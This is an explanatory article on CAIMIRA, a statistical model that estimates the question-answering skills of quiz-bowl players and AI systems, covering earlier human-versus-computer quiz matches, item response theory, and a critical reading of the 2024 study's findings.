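# Jordan Boyd-Graber and CAIMIRA on the question-answering skills of humans and AI

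## Quiz bowl contests between people and computers before 2024

CAIMIRA is a statistical model that uses people's and AI systems' right and wrong answers to quiz questions to estimate which skills each answerer has and which skills each question requires. The name, pronounced "chimera", is short for Content-aware, Identifiable, and Multidimensional Item Response Analysis. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024) introduced the model in *Do great minds think alike?* to examine a then widespread claim that AI had overtaken people at understanding text and reasoning about it. They fitted it to more than 300,000 responses from 155 quiz players and about 70 AI systems. Some of those systems were large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text from enormous amounts of it and answer questions using what they learned. Others were retrievers, which search Wikipedia for passages matching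 a question.

Jordan Boyd-Graber, a University of Maryland computer scientist and one of the CAIMIRA paper's four authors, had worked on quiz-playing computers since 2012 and had staged matches between them and strong human players since 2015. It was much easier to tell who had won these matches than what the winner had been better at.

### How a quiz bowl question works

Quiz bowl is a trivia contest, popular in American schools and universities, whose questions give several clues, from hardest to easiest. On a tossup, any player can press a buzzer to interrupt the question, and must then answer alone. A right answer earns ten points, and a wrong interruption loses five. The team that answers correctly then gets a bonus, a question in several parts that its members discuss. Matches against computers in these years focused mostly on tossups.

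In *Quizbowl*, Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019) analyze a tossup whose answer is Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*. The first clue is that, at the premiere, the librettist played a character who asks for a glass of wine as his dying wish. To answer from this clue, a player has to know that Emanuel Schikaneder wrote the libretto and played Papageno, neither of whom the question names. The second clue is that this character has to ring some bells to summon his love. The third describes a man, also Papageno, who lies about killing a serpent and ends up with a padlock on his mouth. The fourth is the first to include a name, Tamino, and describes the tests he undergoes to rescue Pamina from Sarastro. The last asks for a Mozart opera titled for an enchanted woodwind instrument, which a player can answer with only a passing knowledge of Mozart's titles.

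Question writers make sure that even the opening clue fits only one answer, so a correct early answer is rarely luck. A written test would give the same mark to a player who recognised the clue about Schikaneder and one who waited for the clue about the woodwind, but quiz bowl also records how much of the question each player needed.

Scoring only the final answers can also hide differences between machines. In tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, BERT, an early neural language model, got 9.3% of the questions right after one sentence, compared with 6.2% for a plain search system. By the end of the question, the search system was ahead, 54.5% to 47.0%.

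### From Watson to QANTA

The most famous match between people and a computer used a different format from quiz bowl. In February 2011 IBM's Watson played Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. According to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. *Jeopardy!* players may buzz only after the host has finished reading, and anyone who buzzes too soon is locked out for a fraction of a second. Watson received an electronic signal when the buzzers opened, while Jennings and Rutter had to watch for a light. Oberman (2011), in *Computer creams human 'Jeopardy!' champs*, attributed the victory to Watson repeatedly buzzing before its opponents.

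The human players sometimes buzzed in before Watson. HPCwire's *Watson goes undefeated in three night Jeopardy series* (2011) describes a round in which they did so even on clues where Watson had already worked out the correct response, and Jennings ended that round ahead, $8,600 to $4,800. The final totals don't show how much of the margin came from knowledge and how much from reflexes.

Quiz bowl mostly avoids the reflex problem because players can interrupt a question whenever they are ready. In 2012 Boyd-Graber, Brianna Satinoff, He He and Hal Daumé proposed it as a task for computers and built a website where people could play it online. In *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019) recall that people enjoyed the game enough to play without pay. They add that when the site closed after two weeks, quiz players copied the open-source code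 and carried on without the researchers. The improved successor, Protobowl, logged millions of plays, and CAIMIRA's human answers come from those logs.

The group's own player was QANTA, for "Question Answering is Not a Trivial Activity". Its guesser proposed answers by matching the question against Wikipedia and old quiz questions, and its buzzer decided word by word whether the current best guess was safe enough to give. QANTA tied its first match 200–200 in June 2015, against a team of tournament organisers. On 2 October that year it beat Jennings at the University of Washington. It lost 145–345 at the national high school championship in 2016, but beat a volunteer team of students 260–215 at the same event in 2017.

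Accounts of the Jennings match suggest that the system was uneven. According to Maryland Today's *What Is … a "Jeopardy!"-worthy Computer*, QANTA won the first seven questions, on subjects including a Habsburg general and a play by George Bernard Shaw, before Jennings scored by identifying the film director Fritz Lang. "If it doesn't start watching movies, we have a chance," he said. On the last question, whose answer was a Dutch physicist, Jennings named the wrong man and QANTA answered "natural rubber". Jennings also thought that QANTA, unlike Watson, had beaten him by actually finding answers faster than he did.

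These impressions come from a single evening, and the scores add little to them. The computer lost by 200 points in 2016 and won by 45 in 2017. In UMIACS's *UMD Computerized System Beats Human Quiz Bowl Team at Atlanta Exhibition* (2017), a news item from Maryland's computing institute, Boyd-Graber blamed part of the defeat on a technical fault that left the system that generated guesses unconnected to the one used to score buzzes. For 2017, Shi Feng tuned the buzzer and Pedro Rodriguez developed a better way of generating guesses, but the opponents had also changed. Better knowledge, better timing and a weaker opposing team could each produce such a swing, and the scores can't separate them.

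Other results from these years do not show steady progress by computers either. A system from the company Studio Ousia lost to a high school team in 2016. *Studio Ousia's Quiz Bowl Question Answering System* (Yamada, Tamaki and colleagues, 2018) describes an improved version that beat six top human players by a wide margin in 2017. At the end of 2018, human teams knocked out the computers in the first round of a tournament at Maryland, according to QANTA's *Competitions*, the organisers' own history.

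The choice of questions can also affect the result. Earlier in 2018 the organisers had invited people to write questions to stump computers. Rodriguez and colleagues note that writers who could see a model's answer as they worked produced questions that were significantly harder for machines but no harder for people. A score on such a set depends on the writers' skill at finding weak spots as well as the players' knowledge.

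A match also has only a few dozen questions, too few to compare players reliably. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger point out that a question everybody gets right, or everybody misses, doesn't help separate the players. In their simulation, telling two systems apart with 95% confidence takes about 2,500 questions if every question separates them, and about 15,000 if three quarters are too easy, too hard or wrongly marked. They also object to single scores in general, because answering well involves several abilities, including knowing when not to answer, and a single score fixes a trade-off between them that perhaps nobody chose deliberately.

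### Playing on the same side

By 2018 the group was also pairing people with computers. For *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) recruited 40 quiz bowl enthusiasts from an online forum and 40 novices from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants played a set of 160 new questions with a computer teammate, a search system that updated its guesses every four words. The human decided when to buzz and what to answer.

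The screen could show the computer's ten best guesses with their scores, the passages behind its top guess, and highlighting on the words that led to that guess. Each of these could be on or off, which made eight conditions, including one with no help. The experimenters randomly chose a condition for each question so they could compare each player with and without help. Novices played without opponents, while experts competed against one another.

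After dropping people who had answered very few questions, Feng and Boyd-Graber had 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices. Highlighting improved the experts' accuracy most, while the supporting passages helped novices most. The finer rankings are unreliable because the novices gave only about 75 answers in each of the eight display conditions. On a question about Thoreau's *Civil Disobedience*, three experts who saw the supporting passage answered correctly before the halfway mark. Nobody without the passage answered correctly until 72% of the question had gone by.

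Without the computer's help, novices buzzed much later than experts. With it, they buzzed at about the same point as the experts but still got fewer questions right. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much and could not tell its good suggestions from its bad ones, whereas experts ignored the bad ones. However, three experts also rejected a correct guess of Copernicus, perhaps because the supporting passage contained a confusing "not".

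Feng and Boyd-Graber picked quiz bowl because they thought people and computers had complementary strengths at it. A computer can memorise every poem, and a person can chain clues together or work out wordplay. CAIMIRA is designed to measure complementarity in this sense of having different strengths. Other researchers use the word only when a team does better than either member alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it as the team having a lower error than both the person and the AI system on the same task.

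A person and a computer with different strengths do not necessarily score higher as a team. Suppose that, out of ten questions, the person can answer the first six and the computer the last six, so each scores six alone. Together they would score ten if they always chose the right partner's answer. If they tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, they would get the two shared questions and, on average, half of the other eight, for a total of six. Any gain depends on knowing whom to believe, and the novices made mistakes in judging this.

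In the experiments of *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), with more than 1,500 participants and AI systems about as accurate as the people, every human–AI team outperformed both of its members. However, explaining the AI's advice gave no significant improvement over displaying its confidence. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) repeats a sensible caution from earlier work that complementarity should not be expected without a concrete source, such as access to different information. Feng and Boyd-Graber's analysis compares quiz players with help to players without it, so it shows how much the person gained, but not whether the pair would also have outscored the computer playing alone.

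### Skill and difficulty on one scale

To find out who is strong at what, one needs a way to separate the player from the questions the player happened to face. Educational testers have long used item response theory (IRT) for this, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' skill and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. In the simplest version every player has one number for skill, every question has one number for difficulty, and

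P(correct) = σ(skill − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It turns zero into 0.5, so a question's difficulty is the level of skill at which a player has an even chance of getting it right.

Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, imagine two players, Ken with a skill of 4 and Burt with a skill of 2. On a question of difficulty 3, Ken's margin is 1 and Burt's is −1, and the formula gives:

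| Difficulty of the question | Ken's chance | Burt's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 88% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% |
| 6.5 | 8% | 1% |

The middle question separates the two by 46 percentage points, while the other two questions each separate them by no more than about ten. This is a numerical example of the earlier point about useless questions.

The analyst estimates skills and difficulties from a grid of right and wrong answers. Any set of skills and difficulties implies a probability for each answer, and the fitting procedure searches for the set that makes the whole grid most likely, usually with mild assumptions about how skills and difficulties are distributed. Because the procedure estimates both together, a player who gets seven out of ten hard questions right is rated higher than one who gets seven out of ten easy questions right. This is useful when players have answered different questions,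 as they have on Protobowl.

A single scale predicts poorly, though, when players are good at different things. Say a history specialist gets 90% of history questions and 10% of science questions, a science specialist does the reverse, and both answer equal numbers of each. Both players then have the same total of correct answers, and so do both subjects. The best-fitting model therefore gives the players equal skill and the subjects equal difficulty, and it predicts a 50% chance of a correct answer in all four cases, which is 40 percentage points off each time. Raising the history specialist's skill would improve the prediction for history but worsen the one for science.

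Gor and colleagues make the same objection, arguing that if a history question is ranked harder than a science question, the model implies that anyone who can answer the history question can also answer the science question. The formula actually implies only that every player, even a historian, is more likely to answer the science question correctly. CAIMIRA avoids this problem by giving each player several skills.

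There was already evidence that people and machines differ in which items they find hard. In *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019) wanted to apply IRT to language research datasets that are far too big for human test-takers. They trained 1,000 small neural networks for each of two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether a film review is favourable. They varied the amount of training data and deliberately corrupted some of the labels so that the networks would differ in ability. They then compared the difficulties estimated from the networks with those from 1,000 human workers. The rank correlations were 0.41 for the first task and 0.33 for the second, rising to 0.50 and 0.39 with a more complex network. Two halves of the human group agreed with each other at about 0.99, so noise in the human answers hardly explains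 the gap.

In 2021 Rodriguez, Barrow, Lalor, Boyd-Graber and colleagues applied IRT to the public leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, using 161 systems' answers to 11,873 questions. Rankings by estimated skill were more consistent across samples of questions than rankings by accuracy, most clearly when the samples were small. The model also identified faulty questions, because stronger systems did worse on them than weaker ones. The group briefly tried a version with several skills per system but left most of that work for later.

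## How CAIMIRA estimates skill and difficulty

To estimate several skills for each player, Gor and colleagues needed a large set of questions that both people and AI systems had answered. The people's answers came from the Protobowl logs, which record each player's answer, how long the player took, and whether the site accepted it. The AI systems answered the same questions later under different conditions, and some of the differences affect what the estimated skills mean.

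### Turning quiz logs into items

The researchers split each quiz bowl question into several items by adding its clues one at a time. For example, in a question whose answer is the piano, the first clue is that Paul Wittgenstein commissioned concertos for this instrument that used only the left hand. The second clue is the name of its supposed inventor, Bartolomeo Cristofori, and the third is that its original name referred to playing both loud and soft sounds. The first item contains only the Wittgenstein clue, the second adds the Cristofori clue, and so on.

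This produced 3,042 items. Questions typically have four or five clues, so the items probably come from only 600 to 800 questions, and many share most of their text. In an earlier draft of the paper, Gor and colleagues say they kept only questions with at least 100 human responses.

A Protobowl player usually answers a question once, so the log records that player's result on only one item. The researchers filled in some of the others by assuming that every added clue makes a question easier. They counted a player who was right after the second clue as right on all the later items, and a player who was wrong after the third clue as wrong on the earlier ones. This assumption is usually plausible, though an extra clue can sometimes lead a player to abandon a correct guess. The AI systems answered every item separately, so they could get a short version right and then miss a longer one, which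 the assumption makes impossible in the human data.

The rules also leave gaps in the human data, which probably raise human scores on the early clues. Suppose ten players hear a question. Two answer correctly after the first clue, six wait and answer correctly after the fourth, and two answer wrongly after the fourth. The first item then has two right answers, from the early buzzers, and two wrong ones, from the players who later answered wrongly. The six who waited are left out of the first item because a correct answer doesn't count either way on earlier clues. The human score on that item is 50%, even though only two of the ten players had shown they knew the answer by then. An AI system could not wait, so all its failures on the first clue counted.

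### Twenty human agents and about 70 AI systems

Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, and just five had answered more than 1,500. To get fuller records, Gor and colleagues combined people of similar skill into single agents, choosing members who together had attempted as many questions as possible. They made five agents of each size (1, 5, 10 and 15 people), for a total of 20 agents and 155 people. When several members had answered the same question, the agent's answer was the one given by the majority. If there was no majority, they picked an answer at random, with probability proportional to its share of the votes.

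The 155 people therefore amount to 20 test-takers, only five of them individuals. A group that votes can score much higher than its members. If 15 people each have a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 79% of the time. Real players share gaps in their knowledge, so the gain is smaller in practice. All the players had quiz bowl experience, so even the five individuals are weak evidence about people in general.

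The AI systems ranged from small language models not trained to follow instructions, such as Pythia and OPT, to the strongest commercial models of 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Each language model was given one worked example and had to reply with a word or short phrase, so it could not reason in writing. In some systems, a retriever found passages and a language model picked out an answer from them.

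The retrievers on their own had an easier task. A retriever earned credit if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the Wikipedia documents it returned, up to ten, and it did not have to pick the answer out from the other names in the text. Its estimated skill therefore measures whether a search found the right material, which is closer to an upper limit on how well a system reading those documents could answer than to a measure of question answering itself. The researchers also tested a stricter version that gave credit only for answers in the documents' titles. Several agents were the same retriever returning different numbers of documents, and a longer list from the same search can never score worse than a shorter one.

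Protobowl graded the human answers, while the researchers graded the language models' answers by how closely their spelling matched a list of acceptable answers. They chose the cut-off for a correct answer by comparing it with human judgments on a small sample.

AI systems gave most of the answers. If about 70 systems each answered all 3,042 items, they gave about 213,000 answers, while 20 human agents could give at most 61,000. The fitting procedure counts every answer equally, so the dimensions it finds depend more on how AI systems differ from one another than on how they differ from people. The files Gor published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, contain more items (about 3,820) and responses (about 304,000).

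### Several skills at once

CAIMIRA builds on an older model, multidimensional IRT, which gives each player a list of skills instead of one number. For a player with skills s and a question with sensitivities α and difficulty d,

P(correct) = σ(s·α − d).

The dot product s·α multiplies each skill by the question's sensitivity to it and adds up the results. If a player has skills (2, 1) and a question has sensitivities (0.5, 1) and difficulty 1, the dot product is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. Subtracting the difficulty leaves 1, which σ converts to a 73% chance of a correct answer.

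But different skills and sensitivities can give exactly the same predictions. Doubling every player's skills and halving every question's sensitivities turns the example into (4, 2) and (0.25, 0.5), and the sum is still 2. This is harmless when all skills double, but we can also rescale just one dimension. If we return to the original example, halve everyone's first skill and double every question's sensitivity to it, the player's skills and the question's sensitivities both become (1, 1), and the sum is again 2. The player who seemed twice as good in the first dimension as in the second now seems equally good in both.

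Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine its parameters. Shang, Tang and He (2026) point out in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* that multidimensional IRT fixes its parameters only up to a linear transformation, which can stretch a dimension or blend several into new ones. Analysts can narrow the possibilities by assuming that skills and sensitivities follow particular distributions, but Gor and colleagues say that the usual way of doing this makes fitting unstable when there are many dimensions.

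The older model also represents each question only by an identification number, so it cannot use the similarity between two questions about the piano. It has no estimate for a new question until enough players have answered it.

### CAIMIRA's formula

CAIMIRA gives each question a separate difficulty in every dimension, and a list of relevance weights r:

P(correct) = σ((s − d)·r).

Each question's weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The model subtracts difficulty from skill in each dimension and takes the weighted average of the results. A thermodynamics question, for example, should have most of its weight on dimensions that capture knowledge of physics and analytical reasoning, and little on history.

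In an invented example with two dimensions, a person has skills (1.5, −0.5) and an AI system has skills (0.2, 1.8). Question A has weights (0.8, 0.2) and difficulties (1, 0). The person's skill is 0.5 above the difficulty in the first dimension and 0.5 below it in the second, so the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, which gives a 57% chance of a correct answer. Question B has weights (0.1, 0.9) and difficulties (0, 0.5).

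| | Person's average margin | Person's chance | AI's average margin | AI's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.30 | 57% | −0.28 | 43% |
| Question B | −0.75 | 32% | 1.19 | 77% |

The person is more likely to answer question A, and the AI system is more likely to answer question B. A model with one skill per player cannot produce this pattern.

Averaging also lets a strength in one dimension make up for a weakness in another. If question A depended only on the first dimension, the AI system's chance of answering correctly would be 31%. The 20% weight on the second dimension, where the system is much stronger, raises this to 43%. Averaging makes sense if either ability can lead to the answer, but less so if a question needs both. For example, someone who works out which book a clue describes but has never learned its title still can't answer.

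Making the weights add up to 1 prevents the doubling and halving that was a problem in the older model, but it also makes CAIMIRA less flexible. Every question has the same total sensitivity to skill, and greater skill can never lower the chance of a right answer. But Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *JE-IRT*, fitted a one-skill model to the answers of 112 language models on ten test sets and found many questions that barely separated strong models from weak ones, or on which the strong ones did worse. Rodriguez and colleagues had used such reversals to find faulty questions in SQuAD. CAIMIRA cannot represent these reversals, so it will usually treat a faulty question as merely hard.

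### Computing difficulty from the text

Unlike the older model, CAIMIRA calculates a question's weights and difficulties from its text. A neural network first turns the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. Gor and colleagues used an existing network for this and did not adjust it for quiz questions. If e is the embedding, then

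raw relevance = W_R e + b_R, and raw difficulty = W_D e,

where W_R and W_D are tables of numbers that the model learns, and b_R is a learned starting value for each dimension. Each output is thus a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. A function called softmax turns the raw relevance values into positive weights that sum to 1, by raising e, the base of natural logarithms, to the power of each value and dividing by the total. To get the final difficulties, the model subtracts the average raw difficulty of all the questions in each dimension, which makes the new average zero.

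The embedded text includes what the players saw, the correct answer, and a summary of the answer's Wikipedia page. The researchers wanted the embedding to capture the gap between the clues and the answer. This is a sensible aim, since a clue can be hard because it barely resembles anything in the standard description of its subject. However, all the items cut from one question share the same answer and summary, so the weights may partly reflect what the answer is about rather than what a player must do with the clues. The same applies to unrelated questions with the same answer.

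### Fitting the model

Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them to improve the predictions. The loss for each response is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome. In the example above, the model gave the person a 57% chance of answering question A correctly, so the loss is about 0.56 if the person is right and 0.85 if the person is wrong. Training lowers the average loss over all responses, plus a small penalty on the absolute size of the skills and difficulties. The model has only around 25,000 adjustable numbers, and training took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

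This procedure finds a single best set of values and gives no margin of error for an agent's skill. That matters because the model is fitted to only about 90 agents, which fall into clumps of quiz enthusiasts, retrievers, weak language models and strong ones. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examine when IRT supports claims about AI systems and when it may distort them. Their concerns include small sets of systems and abilities that do not follow a bell curve.

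The researchers chose the number of dimensions by comparing the loss on held-out validation data for several options. The loss fell as they added dimensions up to five, then levelled off. If versions of the same question, cut at different points, were in both the training and validation data, the validation loss would be lower than the loss on entirely new questions.

Five dimensions were useful for these agents and questions, but other data lead to very different numbers. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) studied 172 language models on 22 test sets. They measured the probability that a statistical model ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing scores 0.5. Using one ability per language model gave 0.83 on answers kept out of training, and using a separate ability for each test set raised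 this only to 0.87. In Yao and colleagues' data, predictions kept improving up to about 256 dimensions. Gor and colleagues also chose five dimensions in the earlier draft of the CAIMIRA paper, which included about 30 AI systems, but they interpreted most of them differently in the published version.

### What the answers can and cannot determine

Centring the difficulties on zero gives skill and difficulty a fixed zero point. The formula depends only on the difference between the two, so adding the same list of numbers to both changes nothing. For example, if every agent gained 10 points of skill in the first dimension and every question became 10 points harder in it, all the predictions would stay the same. Requiring the average difficulty to be zero rules out such shifts. An agent with a skill of zero in a dimension then has an even chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty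 that depends on that dimension alone.

Some simple algebra shows that another ambiguity remains. The formula's central term expands to

(s − d)·r = s·r − d·r.

For given weights, a question's difficulties affect the predictions only through d·r, which is the same for every agent. In question A, the difficulties (1, 0) and weights (0.8, 0.2) give 0.8. With the same weights, difficulties of (0.8, 0.8) or (0, 4) would also give 0.8. Each agent's predicted chance of answering correctly is the same with all three pairs of difficulties, so answers to question A, however many there are, can't show which dimension makes it hard.

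Centring doesn't determine the split, because changes to other questions can bring the average back to zero. The same tables W_R and W_D have to work for all 3,042 items, so the split for one question has to be compatible with the others. The penalty on large values also favours (1, 0), which has the smallest total size of the three possible splits (1, compared with 1.6 and 4) and puts all the difficulty in the dimension with the largest weight. A high difficulty rating in a particular dimension may therefore be partly due to the penalty. The answers support the overall difficulty d·r much more directly.

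Relevance weights have a similar problem. Suppose an agent with skills (1, 0) answers one question with weights (0.8, 0.2) and another with weights (0.2, 0.8). Its weighted average skill is 0.8 on the first and 0.2 on the second. An agent with skills (0.8, 0.2) would get the same results on questions with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the results can't distinguish a strong specialist answering mixed questions from a milder specialist answering questions that each depend on one skill. Calculating the weights from the text also rules out some of these alternatives, but how specialised an agent appears still depends on how sharply the model divides the questions.

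Comparing two agents in the same dimension is safer than comparing one agent's skills in two dimensions. Gor and colleagues say that centring allows comparisons across dimensions, but it sets zero at the average difficulty of all questions, counted equally. That average includes questions with almost no weight on the dimension, whose answers give very little information about their difficulty in it. The researchers' charts also mark an average weighted by each question's relevance, which is a better reference point than zero.

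### New questions and new agents

CAIMIRA can rate a question that nobody has answered. It uses only the clues, the answer and the Wikipedia summary to calculate the question's weights and difficulties, then makes a prediction for every agent whose skills it has already estimated.

Later work supports the basic idea, at least for questions that resemble the training data. Truong and colleagues used over 217,000 questions and also mapped embeddings linearly, but to a single difficulty per question. Their predictions were about as good as those made with difficulties estimated in the usual way, from the answers. Shang and colleagues kept several dimensions and also tested their model on new kinds of task. Within one kind of task, it predicted well which questions a given language model would find hard. Across different kinds, it often did little better than chance. Even these scores are better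 than typical, because they are the 90th percentile for each combination of tasks. CAIMIRA's ratings are therefore more trustworthy for a new quiz bowl question than for something like a mathematics problem.

Predicting which skills a question needs may be harder than predicting its overall difficulty. *When Can Text Embeddings Replace Item Calibration?* is a 2026 paper about adaptive tests, which choose each question based on earlier answers. It notes that few studies have checked whether embeddings correspond to the dimensions of multidimensional IRT. An embedding may identify the main trait a question measures but not separate the traits well enough to measure each one.

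Adding a new agent is less convenient because CAIMIRA learns each agent's skills only from its answers, and Gor and colleagues say that a new agent requires retraining the model. They suggest learning to predict an AI system's skills from features such as its size and training data, but they had no comparable information about the human players. Truong and colleagues tried a simple version for AI, predicting a language model's ability from the amount of computing used to train it. With data on 67 models, this method scored 0.82 on the same measure when both the models and the questions were new.

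However, full retraining may be unnecessary. If the questions' weights and difficulties stay fixed, the only unknowns for a new agent are its five skills, which logistic regression, a standard statistical method, can estimate from its answers. Yao and colleagues do this in their model, which represents each question as an arrow whose direction stands for its subject and whose length stands for its difficulty. They left one language model out of training, then added it back by fitting only its list of numbers. With a tenth of that model's usual training answers, the predictions were within half a percentage point of those from training on everything together. When their model used the same embedding network as CAIMIRA, its predictions for six newer language models were 74.1% correct with a tenth of the answers and 75.4% correct with all of them. The same method should work in CAIMIRA for a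 person who has answered enough of the questions, without any information about who that person is.

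## What the 2024 study found humans and AI do better

Gor and colleagues named CAIMIRA's five dimensions themselves by examining the questions with the most weight on each one. They then compared people's and AI systems' accuracy on groups of similar questions. People had their clearest advantage on hard questions that describe something indirectly, though GPT-4o, one of the newest models in the study, had caught up with individual players on these.

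### How the dimensions got their names

The researchers counted a question as belonging to a dimension if its weight there was above 0.6. For each dimension, they fitted a logistic regression to predict this label from the question's features, including its subject, number of clues, references to time periods, and many measures of language, such as sentence complexity. Another feature, the WikiMatchScore, measures how closely a question resembles the Wikipedia page about its answer. The researchers named each dimension to fit the features with the largest statistically significant effects. They also drew on Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education that distinguishes stages of learning such as recalling, understanding and applying.

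The regression describes a question's subject and wording, not how anyone worked out the answer. It can show that a dimension's questions mention few names and have little in common with Wikipedia. The researchers interpret such questions as calling for a particular kind of reasoning, which the regression can't show.

### The five dimensions

In the study, abductive recall means working out from indirect clues what is being described, then recalling its name. Questions that require it often narrate events or describe characters from fiction without naming them, and have low WikiMatchScores. One describes a girl who owns a stuffed elephant, plays a black-nosed sheep in a Christmas play and sees herself in an infinite mirror; the answer is Ramona Quimby, from Beverly Cleary's children's books. People did well on such questions, while most AI systems struggled.

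The history and events dimension covers questions about how people, places and events are related. In Gor and colleagues' example, the answer is Richard I of England, and the clue is a man killed by a crossbow bolt while besieging a castle. The largest language models did best on these questions, often beating both people and retrievers.

The scientific facts dimension covers specialised concepts, such as the mitochondrion, the part of a cell whose DNA comes only from the mother. People and large language models both did well on it, as did retrievers if they could return enough documents. In the group of questions with the most weight on this dimension, one retriever found the answer 84.1% of the time with one document and 99.5% with ten.

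Questions about cultural records ask who did what and were easy for most agents. One asks which scientist wrote *Opticks* and split white light with a prism. The answer is Isaac Newton.

The "complex semantics" group covers long, detailed questions with unusual words that closely match a Wikipedia page. For example, one asks for the leader who ordered the Goliad Massacre and was badly injured by French cannon fire in the Pastry War (Antonio López de Santa Anna). A retriever that simply matches words found the answer to 96.0% of the questions in this group. Smaller language models trained to follow instructions averaged 79.7%, and those without that training averaged 48.0%.

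To compare accuracy, the researchers sorted the items into twelve groups by how much each dimension contributed to their difficulty. For each dimension, the table below shows the group with the highest average weight on it, giving that weight and the percentage of correct answers.

| Main dimension (average weight) | Single human | 15-person team | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
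| Abductive recall (0.62) | 76.2 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 49.5 | 48.8 |
| History and events (0.60) | 85.0 | 89.0 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| Scientific facts (0.69) | 88.7 | 97.2 | 99.3 | 97.2 | 98.8 |
| Cultural records (0.58) | 89.6 | 95.9 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Complex semantics (0.41) | 82.5 | 87.7 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 95.2 |
| All items | 84.2 | 90.6 | 96.2 | 90.9 | 90.6 |

The groups' labels describe their contents only loosely. The "Sci. Reason" group includes clues about *Bridge to Terabithia* and the pop song "My Life Would Suck Without You", as well as a longer version of the question about Ramona Quimby. Its average weight on abductive recall is 0.46, compared with 0.29 on scientific facts. The "Hist. Reason" group includes clues about Scooby-Doo and the planet Neptune.

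### An earlier set of names

In their earlier draft, Gor and colleagues called the five dimensions Geography, History and Culture, Scientific Reasoning, Periphrastic Narrations, and Entity Specificity. Periphrasis means describing something in a roundabout way, and the questions in the Periphrastic Narrations dimension told a story, usually fictional, without naming the people or things in it. They later described abductive recall in almost the same way.

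The scientific dimension changed more between the draft and the published paper. The draft reported that all AI systems, including GPT-4, struggled with questions that needed scientific reasoning, which some people answered very well. Its example was a clue about something whose density parameter, in its non-relativistic form, falls off with the cube of the scale factor (the answer is matter). In the published paper, the same clue appears in an easy science group, the dimension is called scientific *facts*, and large language models do well on it.

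Between the two versions, the researchers added dozens of AI systems, many of them stronger, and used different features to interpret the dimensions. The results don't separate the effects of these changes, but they show that the dimensions' names depend on who took the test and how the researchers described the questions. The dimension for indirect description is the best supported of the five because it appeared in both versions. Its new name, "abductive recall", is a stronger claim than the old one, "periphrastic narration", because it describes a mental process rather than a style of writing.

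### Checking the headline claim

Gor and colleagues write in the abstract of the published paper that people outperform AI systems in "knowledge-grounded abductive and conceptual reasoning". They say large models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B are better at retrieving specific information and reasoning from facts, particularly when it is clear what information is missing.

The accuracy figures support the claim about abduction for most of the AI systems. In the hardest abduction group, single players beat GPT-4 Turbo by nearly 27 percentage points, but GPT-4o tied with them at 76.2%. In the other eleven groups, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B all beat single players. GPT-4o also beat the 15-person team in those eleven groups, but not in the hardest one.

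The claim about conceptual reasoning has less support. In the "Sci. Reason" group, the closest match, single players scored 87.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B both scored 88.6%. The 15-person team scored 92.4%, but GPT-4o scored 94.1%.

Some of the paper's text also conflicts with its own figures. Gor and colleagues write that AI systems, including GPT-4 Turbo, struggle with both the hardest abduction group and another hard group called "Mixed Bag", in marked contrast to people. Weaker AI systems did struggle on Mixed Bag, but GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.9%, compared with 84.2% for the 15-person team and 74.9% for single players. In the conclusion, the researchers write that GPT-4 Turbo matches individual people on complex abductive questions. Only GPT-4o did so in the hardest group, and they correctly write earlier in the paper that people surpass GPT-4 Turbo.

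Judging by its percentages, the hardest group has about 280 of the 3,042 items, or 9%. On that estimate, GPT-4o made more than half its mistakes in this group, about 67 out of 116, which its overall score of 96.2% does not show.

People's advantage in this group may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. First, most of the group's items contain only the first clue, and the rules for filling in missing human answers probably raise human scores on early clues. Second, most of the answers came from AI systems, so the "hardest" questions are mainly those that were hard for AI systems. People would probably have looked worse on questions chosen for being hard for people. Neither problem affects the comparison between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which answered the same items under the same rules.

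### Questions that the models may have seen

Gor and colleagues warn against taking the near-perfect scores as evidence of superhuman ability. The questions had been public since 2011, and nobody outside the companies knew exactly what text the commercial models were trained on, so the training data might have included the questions and their answers. In a footnote, the researchers also say they are "highly dubious" of claims that AI has surpassed people, especially claims based on multiple-choice tests with plenty of study material online.

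If the AI systems had already seen the questions, their scores would be higher as a result. That possibility casts more doubt on their lead in the other eleven groups than on people's lead in the hardest one. It could also explain part of GPT-4o's improvement over GPT-4 Turbo. The obvious remedy is to write new questions, which researchers from the same group had already begun to do.

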